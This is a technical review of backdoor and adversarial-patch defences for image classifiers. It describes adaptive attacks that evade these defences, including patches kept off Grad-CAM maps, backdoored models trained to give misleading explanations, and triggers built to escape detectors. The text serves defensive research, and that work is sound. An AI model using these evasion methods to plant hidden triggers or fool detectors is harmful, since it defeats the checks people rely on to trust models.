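Most attackers in the tests so far did not try to avoid the defence. A real attacker may have read the same papers as the defender, and detectors have a poor record against such attackers. Chou and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods for adversarial images. Researchers therefore test defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. For a defence based on salient features, the test is whether a trigger can still work without being highlighted in the saliency map. If it can, the defender will cut out a harmless region, paste it onto other images and find nothing wrong.

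### Keeping a patch off the saliency map

In 2018 Chou and colleagues tried to fool the Grad-CAM step of SentiNet on an ordinary ImageNet network. They could control the Grad-CAM map precisely when they changed any pixel they liked. When they were limited, like a localised attacker, to a small area in the top left corner, they could not move the map's bright area to the bottom right. It stayed close to the changed pixels. They could make the bright area fade, but the patch then fooled the network less often.

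They also computed patches to both fool the network and avoid showing up on the map, varying the weight given to each aim. For each setting, they made 40 patches and put each one on 100 images, giving 4,000 attempts. At the best setting, about 10% of attempts met both aims.

Chou and colleagues counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the highlighted region was below 0.5, so part of a "hidden" patch could still end up in the mask and change how the model classifies held-out images. The 10% is therefore not SentiNet's failure rate. It is also an average over 40 patches, and a real attacker would use the best one. But Chou and colleagues describe the variation between patches as slight, so the best was probably not much better than the average.

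Chou and colleagues relied more on argument for the step that subtracts other objects from the mask. They considered a patch with a part that resembles another class, which SentiNet might subtract. They thought such a patch would be very hard to make and left the question to other researchers. But Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that subtraction can delete even an ordinary patch, so this step may be easier to defeat than Chou and colleagues argued.

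### Patches designed against Jujutsu

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on their own defence, Jujutsu. They used patches covering 7% of the image, which fooled undefended networks 99% of the time. When they designed the patches to stay out of Jujutsu's suspect box, the success rate fell to an average of 4.9% across four datasets.

Limited computing power restricted this attack. A single patch for the scene classifier took about 18 days to compute, even with five noisy copies of each image instead of the usual 50. Chen and colleagues estimate that 50 copies would have taken about 540 days. They also used only 200 training images, compared with 2,000 for their ordinary patches. An attacker with more resources might therefore do better than 4.9%.

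They then designed patches to survive Jujutsu's repair stage. If the defender replaces only half of the suspect box, the rest of the patch may still make the model give the attacker's answer, in which case Jujutsu cancels its alarm. Patches designed for this case succeeded 48% of the time on average, and 22% of the time when the defender replaced the whole box. Patches designed to survive 75% replacement almost never worked.

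Replacing the whole box should remove the patch, so most of the remaining successes probably came from attacks that Jujutsu failed to detect. On ImageNet, the patches designed for half replacement fooled the undefended network 76.8% of the time, and Jujutsu missed 23.5% of the attacks. These patches were weaker than ordinary ones, which made them harder to detect.

The reason lies in Jujutsu's rule that both held-out images must change. If a patch works on a share p of images, independently each time, it takes over both with probability p², so the share of images on which it works and also escapes detection is

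p × (1 − p²)

This is about 2% for a patch that works 99% of the time and about 31% for one that works 76.8% of the time. The worst case for the defender is about 38%, when p is 58%. The measured result on ImageNet was only about 18% (0.768 × 0.235), so assuming independence is too pessimistic here. The calculation still shows why a less universal patch can do better against this rule.

Counting changed predictions over many held-out images, as SentiNet does, reduces the problem. A patch that works on 58% of images would change the prediction on about 58 of 100, while a small harmless object would change it on only a few. In the earlier example with the mug and the bus, a sticker with F = 58 and C = 0.90 would still be far above the line, which is at 0.60.

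### Training a network to hide its trigger

The SentiNet and Jujutsu tests used patches on networks that nobody had tampered with, so the attacker could change only the patch. An attacker who plants a backdoor may also control training. The Februus paper tested this case in 2020 by training networks on Belgian traffic signs to keep the trigger off the Grad-CAM map. Mild training pressure made little difference, and Februus still removed the trigger. Strong pressure lowered the network's accuracy, the attack's success rate and the network's confidence together. Average confidence fell below 20%, so a buyer could notice that something was wrong.

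Networks trained to produce random maps, or maps that pointed away from the trigger, showed similar trends. Large changes to the whole image while the model was in use misled Grad-CAM, but they also stopped the network from responding to the trigger.

Other adaptive attacks made the backdoor more complicated. When two triggers on a face-recognition network shared a target, the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time after Februus repaired the images. When each trigger had its own target, it succeeded 0.04% of the time. A trigger that worked on only 50 of the network's 170 people was harder to defend against. Februus cut its success rate from 98.0% to 15.2%, and the network classified 83.6% of the repaired images correctly, compared with more than 91% in the other two tests. This may be because the network has to recognise both the trigger and the person, so the map may also cover parts of the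 face.

These results support the assumption about salient features. In all three sets of tests, hiding the trigger's influence also weakened the attack. This is expected if the map measures influence fairly well, because the trigger must outweigh the rest of the picture, which it can't do with little influence.

### When the compromised model produces the map

All of these tests came from the defences' designers. A failed attack may show that the defence is strong, or only that nobody found the right attack. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls training can make a backdoored model produce misleading explanations, which defeats both SentiNet and Februus.

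This conflicts with the Februus result from two years earlier, where hiding the trigger greatly weakened the attack. The later finding should carry more weight, because a defence has to withstand the best available attack, so one successful attack matters more than several failed ones. The evidence therefore still supports a trade-off between power and concealment for patches on untampered models, but a defender whose model may contain a backdoor cannot rely on that trade-off.

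The trigger's influence is still concentrated in these models, and covering the sticker would still restore the original answer. But the saliency map fails because the defender computes it from weights the attacker chose. Noppel and colleagues point out that a gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, which is not strictly the same as relevance.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the trigger's signal inside the network has strength a and adds 12 × (1 − e^(−a)) points to the target's score. At a = 5, the trigger adds 11.9 points, but the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.08. A method that multiplies the gradient by the signal would attribute only 0.4 points to the trigger, even though removing it would lower the score by 11.9.

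A misleading map can also give false reassurance. SentiNet would test a harmless region, and Februus would repair the wrong part of the picture, leaving the trigger in place. The table shows which defences depend on the suspect model's own map or gradients.

| Defence | How it chooses a region | How it tests the region |
|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Grad-CAM on the suspect model | the model's answers on other images |
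| Jujutsu | gradients of the suspect model | the model's answers on other images and after repair |
| Februus | Grad-CAM on the suspect model | no separate test |
| TRIM | a separate segmentation model | the model's answer after replacing the region |
| PatchCleanser | fixed masks over the whole image | the model's answers under the masks |
| STRIP | uses the whole image | the model's probabilities on blended images |

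SentiNet and Jujutsu test regions in a way that doesn't depend on the map, but this helps only if they test the right region.

Backdoors are one of several ways to attack explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys a range of these attacks, most of which change the data, the model or the explanation itself. A map-based defence is therefore safest when the defender can trust the model. Abbasi and colleagues recommend recording where a model came from and using signed checkpoints, which are model files with a digital signature that reveals later changes. These measures can stop someone from replacing a good model with a compromised one, but they don't help if the original supplier is the attacker.

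### Replies that do not rely on one map

The most direct response is to cover or replace parts of the image and look only at the model's predictions. A misleading gradient can't affect this test. To evade it, the model would have to keep predicting the target class after the trigger was removed, and a model that did this on many ordinary images would have poor clean accuracy.

The attacker might still interfere with the pattern the defender uses to cover a region, a possibility Chou and colleagues considered in 2018. Someone who controls training could teach the network to associate SentiNet's inert pattern with the target class, and the pattern would then no longer show how much a region hides. The defender can guard against this by checking the pattern's effect on the model or by choosing the pattern only after training. Using random noise as the pattern makes it hard to predict exactly.

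A defender can also use an independent model to propose the regions. TRIM, the defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, does this, so an attacker who trained the classifier can't tamper with the model that divides the image. But Tramèr and colleagues had shown that image changes can control the position and size of the segments a neural network produces, which is partly why Chou and colleagues kept their slow segmentation algorithm in 2018. TRIM uses a neural network for this step and ignores large segments, so an adaptive test should check whether a small trigger can end up inside a large segment. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set out to answer five questions in their experiments, none of which involves an attacker who knows the defence.

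An independent classifier is less useful for drawing the map. A planted trigger strongly affects the compromised network but may have little effect on a clean one, as with the yellow square on traffic signs in 2017, so a clean network's map might not show it. The defender could compare the two classifiers' predictions instead, but someone who already has a trustworthy classifier for the task may not need the suspect one.

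Noppel and colleagues suggest looking for agreement among several explanation methods. In their 2022 tests, a model trained to mislead one method did not generally mislead the others. An attacker could try to mislead several methods at once, but the team left that experiment to future work. Unmanipulated maps can also disagree, as they did in the 2020 benchmark by Lin and colleagues, so treating disagreement alone as a sign of attack would cause false alarms.

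They also found that these backdoors change a network's weights more than ordinary backdoors do, which may help a defender who has an earlier, clean copy of the model to compare. To defend against this kind of backdoor, *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a method that uses batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals inside the network with averages recorded during training.

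*TED-LaST* (2025) examines how benign and malicious inputs separate across the network's layers instead of using saliency maps. It was designed for adaptive attackers, including those who modify training or poison the data to make the two groups harder to tell apart. However, it depends on the suspect model's internal activity, which an attacker can try to manipulate.

Certified defences offer a different kind of answer. For the images it covers, PatchCleanser's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every mask.

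### What a sound test includes

Abad and colleagues' 2025 review of backdoor defences draws mainly on papers from nine leading AI and security conferences. The table combines the review's main recommendations with its findings.

| A sound test includes | What published tests do |
|---|---|
| different kinds of attack, both established and recent | most use one to five attacks, and the newest of the five most popular dates from 2021 |
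| easy and hard datasets, and several types of network | most use three datasets and one to three types of network |
| clean accuracy, including on models with no backdoor | 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy |
| running time compared with no defence | about 5% report it |
| repeated runs, with the average and the spread | Abad and colleagues give no share, but they found large variation when they repeated tests |
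| an adaptive attacker | about 58% consider one |

They also recommend publishing the code, which about 80% of papers do, and putting the same effort into tuning every defence in a comparison.

By the review's count, about 55% of papers at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences consider an adaptive attacker. This doesn't match its introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" run such tests. Considering an adaptive attacker doesn't ensure that a defence is secure. The tests of SentiNet, Jujutsu and Februus would all count, but a later attack still defeated two of these defences.

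The review's own experiments show that neither attack success rate nor accuracy on clean images is enough on its own to judge a defence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a defence called AIBD cut the average attack success rate to 0.1% when 1% of the training images were poisoned, but the resulting networks classified only 2.9% of clean images correctly. Another defence, BadExpert, kept clean accuracy at 82.1% but left the attack success rate at 73.9%.

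A defence can also do harm when there is no attack. With no poisoned images, AIBD left clean accuracy at only 3.6%. Most buyers will have a clean model, so this loss of accuracy may affect them more often than a backdoor would.

A defence that works well on one dataset can do badly on another. On ImageNet, Metasift was the only defence to combine a low attack success rate (at most 1%) with reasonable clean accuracy (roughly 66% to 80%). On CIFAR-100, it left clean accuracy at about 12%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they could be. But a buyer who doesn't know the attack may have no better way to choose the settings.

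Simple attacks are also worth testing. On CIFAR-100, the simple patch attack from *BadNets* still succeeded 93.8% of the time against a defence that clusters the training data. Abad and colleagues therefore reject the common assumption that a defence that handles difficult attacks will also handle simple ones.

One experiment was repeated ten times for each defence to measure the effect of chance. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A paper that reports a single run could therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is.

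Abad and colleagues did not rerun SentiNet, Jujutsu or Februus, so these figures don't directly measure how well those three defences work. Abbasi and colleagues add that defences should also be tested against attacks on object detection and segmentation, since good results on classification may not carry over.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM (September 2026) on eight kinds of trigger and reported clean accuracy and running time. They repeated the main tests with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of the attack success rate never exceeded 0.72 percentage points. But both of their main datasets have only ten classes. They also chose the limit on segment size by looking at where attacks succeeded least. On CIFAR-10, about 2% of attacks succeeded with a limit of 20% or 30% of the image, compared with 8.5% with no effective limit. They kept the limit at 25% for all the other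 tests, which is better than tuning it for each attack, but a defender with no examples of the trigger could not have chosen it this way.

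## Triggers that are not small, fixed or salient

An attacker can choose a trigger that the defence wasn't built for, instead of trying to hide a sticker from it. SentiNet, Jujutsu and Februus rely on the trigger's influence being concentrated in one part of the image. SentiNet and Jujutsu also rely on that part keeping its influence when the defender pastes it onto other images. Researchers have built triggers that lack one or both of these properties, and a few that aren't patterns in the image.

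### Patterns spread over the whole image

The trigger formula x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d also describes a blended trigger, where the mask m has the same small value everywhere. If m is 0.1, every pixel is 90% photograph and 10% pattern. The suspect region is the entire picture, so pasting it onto a held-out image would leave nothing of that image to test. A warped trigger bends the picture slightly, moving pixels instead of adding a pattern, so there is nothing to cut out.

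In 2022 Do and colleagues compared Februus with their own method, Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF), on five kinds of trigger. Without a defence, each kind worked on more than 99% of images. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded with each defence.

| Trigger | Februus, CIFAR-10 | Februus, traffic signs | AIF, CIFAR-10 | AIF, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches | 12.6% | 21.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
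| Blended noise | 43.6% | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended pictures | 92.7% | 97.8% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Different for each image | 49.5% | 70.0% | 5.3% | 0.05% |
| Warping | 98.7% | 70.1% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Februus did best on patches, as expected, because it removes the part of the image that is brightest in a Grad-CAM map. It also lowered clean accuracy on the compromised CIFAR-10 networks by 27 to 56 percentage points. Its designers choose the threshold to keep this loss below 2%, so the retest probably used settings they would have rejected. A higher threshold would remove less of each image, so it is unlikely to improve the results for blended and warped triggers. The patch results are far worse than the 0.25% that Doan and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 in 2020, but they are weaker evidence against the method than the results for blended and warped triggers.

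Input filtering doesn't look for a region. It passes every image through a network that rebuilds the picture, in the hope that the trigger gets lost on the way. The simpler of the two versions, Variational Input Filtering (VIF), compresses the image into a short code z and rebuilds it as x°. Its training minimises

−log p(y | x°) + λ₁ ‖x° − x‖ + λ₂ D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is small when the classifier still gives the rebuilt image its correct label y, and the second is small when the rebuilt image resembles the original. The third limits how much information about the image the code can carry, which forces the filter to discard details. AIF replaces this third term with an opposing network that keeps generating triggers for the filter to remove.

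Rebuilding every image with AIF lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points on CIFAR-10, though hardly at all on traffic signs. The defender also needs labelled clean images to train the filter. Do and colleagues used 70% of each test set, which is 7,000 images for CIFAR-10.

STRIP is a simpler option for blended triggers, because these are often universal and can survive further blending. Do and colleagues found it effective against both kinds in their main tests, but it did poorly when the noise was strong. Later results varied more. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran STRIP on ten combinations of dataset and network. The AUC here measures how well STRIP separates triggered images from clean ones, rather than backdoored models from clean ones. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.96 for a blended trigger and from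 0.36 to 0.73 for warping, where 0.5 is chance.

### Large patches and objects

A large trigger is still confined to one region, but SentiNet's 2018 size tests showed that a patch covering more than about 35% of the image can pass the transplantation test because it hides so much of each held-out picture. A large enough picture of a real toaster has the same effect.

Large triggers also make images harder to repair, as the Post-it notes did for Februus. In 2022, Do and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 patches to 23 pixels, which would cover about half the area of a 32-by-32-pixel image if the patch were square. After VIF, the attack succeeded only 7.2% of the time, but the network classified only about 17% of the attacked images correctly.

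Do and colleagues could still detect attacks by classifying each image before and after filtering and raising the alarm if the label changed. With the 23-pixel patches, this method missed 6.8% of attacks and flagged 14.1% of clean images. That false-alarm rate is too high for a busy system, but the result shows that a defender can sometimes recognise an attack without being able to undo it.

### A different trigger for each image

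An input-aware attack uses a trigger generator, a network g that designs a separate trigger for every image. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, describe the result roughly like this:

- Image x with its own trigger g(x) receives the target class.
- Image x with another image's trigger g(x̂) receives its true label.

The transplantation test fails on these triggers because they rarely work on other images. In Ma and colleagues' networks, images with another image's trigger still received the right label 81% to 96% of the time, and 88.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. Even a defender who cut out the trigger perfectly would therefore see at most about 11 of 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images change to the target class, close to what a harmless object might cause. These triggers are also scattered over separate parts of the image, so the assumption that a trigger is concentrated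 in one region fails too.

Ma and colleagues rebuilt SentiNet and tested it on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real, with recall R, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

SentiNet scored about 94% on both datasets with ordinary triggers, but zero with input-aware triggers, where it caught none of the 2,000 attacked images in either test. STRIP fell from about 92% to below 30% because it blends another picture into the image, which breaks the match between the image and its trigger.

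The evidence conflicts on how well Neural Cleanse detects these backdoors. In 2022, Ma and colleagues found that it identified the target class in only 8 of 43 compromised traffic-sign networks. The same year, Do and colleagues found that it flagged networks backdoored with the input-aware attack on three of four datasets. This surprised them because the paper that introduced the attack had reported that Neural Cleanse failed completely. Neural Cleanse still couldn't remove the backdoors it had detected.

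A defence that only removes things depends less on persistence. TRIM, for example, still stopped most input-aware attacks, although it did worse against them than against attacks with other triggers.

The 2023 paper by Liu, Li and colleagues proposes another approach, TeCo, which needs only the network's final answers and no clean images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity, and records the level at which the answer first changes, or a 6 if it never does. The answer for a clean image tends to change at similar levels across the corruptions, while a trigger may be fragile under one corruption and survive another. TeCo measures this variation with the standard deviation of the recorded levels.

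Suppose three corruptions change a clean photograph's label at levels 3, 3 and 4, and a triggered photograph's label at levels 1, 2 and 6. The standard deviation of the levels is 0.47 for the clean photograph and 2.16 for the triggered one.

Across the ten combinations, TeCo's AUC was between 0.81 and 0.99 for input-aware triggers and between 0.89 and 0.99 for warping. STRIP's AUC for input-aware triggers was between 0.25 and 0.43 in nine of the ten but 0.94 in the tenth, which used a large transformer, so the choice of network can matter as much as the trigger. TeCo's lowest AUC, 0.68, was for a simple patch on a small transformer, so it is better used alongside the tests for localised triggers than in place of them. It also takes up to 75 extra classifications per image, and with one fixed threshold for all attacks, its accuracy was only about 79%.

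### Triggers that work only on some classes

A source-specific trigger can be an ordinary sticker that works only on certain kinds of input, such as particular people's faces. Its influence is still concentrated, so covering the sticker disables the trigger. Its effect persists only on held-out images from the classes it works on.

In 2020, Doan and colleagues tested Februus against a face-recognition trigger meant to work for only 50 of 170 people. Februus cut the trigger's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. Before the defence, the trigger had also worked for the other 120 people, with success rates of up to 17.7%. Februus lowered accuracy on clean faces from 90.7% to 89.6%.

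Doan and colleagues could have lowered the attack's 15% success rate further by removing more of each image, but this would have caused more mistakes. In 2022, Ma and colleagues still listed Februus among the defences vulnerable to source-specific attacks, which is fair if a 15% success rate is too high.

The leak helps a defender who uses the transplantation test. If held-out images are spread evenly over the 170 people, the chosen 50 contribute about 29 changed answers per 100 images (0.98 × 50/170). Leakage could add up to 12 more. In the earlier invented example with the mug and the bus, a small sticker with F = 29 and C = 0.90 would lie well above the line at 0.78, so SentiNet would catch it. Jujutsu requires both of its held-out images to change, which would happen only 8% to 17% of the time.

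If the trigger works on only one source class, the count of changed answers could be close to zero, and the defender would judge the sticker clean. The defender can instead count changed answers separately for each class, since a trigger that works on one person should change the answers for nearly all of that person's pictures. This requires several held-out images of each person the system is trained to recognise.

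Ma and colleagues also describe SCAn, a statistical method built to detect source-specific attacks. It checks whether the network's internal features for one class split into two groups. Its designers estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more, so an intruder might get through a face-recognition gate dozens of times before being caught.

### A relation between objects

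Some triggers consist of ordinary objects in a particular arrangement. In *CIS-BA* (December 2025), Zhao, Lang and colleagues planted a backdoor in two object detectors. Any person holding any umbrella overhead triggered it. Depending on the version, the detector labelled the person a stop sign or missed the person. In six videos with different lighting, distances and angles, the attack succeeded in about 99% of frames on average.

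Zhao and colleagues tried three kinds of defence:

- **Saliency maps.** For the version that produced a stop sign, Grad-CAM showed influence spread naturally over the person and the umbrella, with no unusually bright spot. For the version that made the person disappear, no relevant region stood out. These are individual examples, not a measured detection rate.
- **Mixing in other objects.** Detector Cleanse, a relative of STRIP for object detectors, flagged 16.7% of 30 triggered samples in the first version and 3.3% in the second. Adding features from other objects probably disturbed the arrangement that formed the trigger.
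- **Trigger reconstruction.** Zhao and colleagues argue that a method called DJANGO must fail because it searches for a small, fixed pattern. They give no figures for this, so it remains an argument.

The umbrella still strongly influences the prediction. By the definition of the trigger, removing it from the picture should change the label from "stop sign" back to "person". A defence that removes whole objects might therefore detect an anomaly, although Zhao and colleagues did not test one. Pasting the umbrella alone onto another photograph would reveal little unless it landed above someone's head.

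A defender has a better chance of detecting the attack in the training data. The attackers changed the labels of 1,779 of the 118,287 images, but not the images themselves. A defender who compared the labels with the output of an independent detector would find hundreds of people labelled "stop sign" or not labelled.

### Triggers inside the network

A trigger need not be in the image either. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (July 2026), Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to a single changed number in one of the network's feature maps. The attacker leaves the camera image unchanged and alters that number by disturbing the chip while it runs, for example with an electromagnetic pulse.

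They ran four established defences on small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Activation Clustering (which looks for two groups in the network's internal activity) and ABS (which looks for neurons with an unusual effect on the output).

| Place of the trigger | Defences that detected it, digits | Defences that detected it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel of the image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
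| First convolutional layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

On digits, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a compact trigger only for the pixel backdoor. For triggers in the second layer, it sometimes flagged a class unrelated to the attack. None of the four defences uses a saliency map, but one would probably not help, because if the defender computed it later, on an undisturbed chip, it would show only a normal run.

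Hommes and colleagues also gave STRIP an advantage by assuming that the defender knows about the fault and can reproduce it during the test. STRIP then detected the backdoor almost perfectly, but also rejected nearly all clean images. This makes sense, because adding the fault activates the backdoor whatever the image contains.

Hardware defences are more promising. A device can have circuits that detect disturbances, or it can perform important calculations several times and compare the results. The attack requires both a compromised model and physical access to the device, so it is a much greater concern for small embedded systems than for models in guarded data centres.

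### Looking for traces inside the model

Every successful trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the true class somewhere in the network. This suggests a weaker form of the assumption: a trigger may be faint or scattered in the image, but it must still leave a conspicuous trace in the model's internal activity or weights.

Beatrix, Ma and colleagues' own defence from 2022, relies on this idea. It examines which internal features are active together, using a Gram matrix:

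G_ij = Σ_k a_ik · a_jk

Here a_ik is the activity of feature i at position k. In a made-up example, one feature responds to wings and another to metal, and each has two positions. On a clean picture of an airplane, their activities are (3, 0) and (2, 0), so G = 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6. On a triggered picture of a dog, they are (3, 0) and (0, 2), so G = 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. The two features are now active at different positions, but each is as active as before, so a test based on average activity would miss the difference.

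Beatrix also computes versions of this matrix that give more weight to strong activity. It compares the results with those for clean images of the predicted class and flags an image that deviates too far. With 30 clean images per class, it achieved F1 scores of 99.8% on traffic signs and 97.2% on CIFAR-10 against input-aware triggers. SentiNet scored zero on the same measure. Beatrix also worked against ordinary triggers, and it detected 98.5% of images with a trigger made of faint reflections, at a false positive rate of 1%.

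An attacker who controls training can make the network's internal activity look more normal. When Ma and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, one version of the attack had a 94.6% success rate and kept 89.8% clean accuracy, only about four points below an ordinary input-aware backdoor. The Beatrix detector caught only 51.7% of attacked images at a 1% false positive rate. On traffic signs, it still caught 93.6% at the same setting. The version that cut detection to 14% also cut clean accuracy to 69.5%.

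TeCo had a similar weakness in 2023. One adapted attack lowered its AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.87 to 0.59 and still succeeded 92% of the time, though the same approach did little damage on two other datasets.

In the broadest comparison, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, the internal features and the weights. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 on one type of network. Pixel change is the mean squared difference from the clean image, multiplied by 10,000. Separation is how clearly triggered and clean images form two groups inside the network, from 0 (thoroughly mixed) to 1 (completely separate). Concentration is high when the channels that respond strongly to the trigger also strongly influence later layers.

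| Attack | Success rate | Pixel change | Separation | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100% | 26.4 | 0.51 | 16.2 |
| BppAttack (slightly coarser colours) | 99.8% | 0.9 | 0.50 | 21.0 |
| WaNet (warping) | 98.5% | 7.2 | 0.38 | 9.3 |
| Adap-Patch (made to mix with clean features) | 92.2% | 151 | 0.05 | 10.2 |
| Narcissus (poisoned images keep their true labels) | 98.9% | 325 | −0.01 | 2.1 |
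| Grond (made to leave little trace in the weights) | 92.9% | 8.6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |

BppAttack is the clearest case of a subtle trigger that leaves a strong trace inside the network. It changes the image about 29 times less than the visible patch does by this measure, yet its triggered images stand apart just as clearly, and its effect on the channels is more concentrated. Adap-Patch and Narcissus seem well hidden by the separation score. But on another measure, based on the directions in which the two groups differ most, they scored 1.91 and 1.90, close to the patch's 2.01. Grond leaves little trace in the weights but produces fairly clear groups in the features.

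No attack had the smallest trace in all three places, even when Tajalli and colleagues left out attacks that often failed. Including those attacks could distort the comparison, because a backdoor that never formed leaves no trace.

Attacks that left weaker traces in the image did not reliably leave stronger ones in the weights or features. Within each dataset, the rank correlation between traces in the image and in the weights averaged −0.28, and between the image and the features it averaged only −0.09. Grond, the most balanced attack, was near the 42nd percentile in its worst category, which is about average. These rankings compare attacks with one another, so they don't show whether a defender could tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

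The weaker assumption therefore has reasonable support as a description of the attacks tested so far, but is harder to turn into a defence. Tajalli and colleagues point out that their measurements may require access to the trigger, the poisoned data or the model's internals. Many of these measurements compare triggered images with clean ones, and a defender usually has no triggered images. The weight measurements also cover only convolutional networks. Beatrix shows that some traces are detectable without knowing the trigger, at least when the attacker hasn't trained the model to suppress them.

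### Matching the defence to the trigger

The table pairs each kind of trigger with a defence worth trying. Some pairings have been tested directly, but the class-by-class count and the label check are inferred from how the attacks work.

| Trigger | What fails | Defence to try |
|---|---|---|
| Blended over the whole image | concentration | STRIP or input filtering |
| Warped | concentration | input filtering or TeCo |
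| Large patch or object | small size | comparing the answers before and after filtering |
| Different for each image | persistence, and often concentration | Beatrix, TeCo or input filtering |
| Limited to some classes | persistence across classes | Februus, or a transplantation test counted class by class |
| Relation between objects | concentration in one region | checking training labels with an independent detector |
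| Inside the network | presence in the image | hardware fault detection and repeated calculations |
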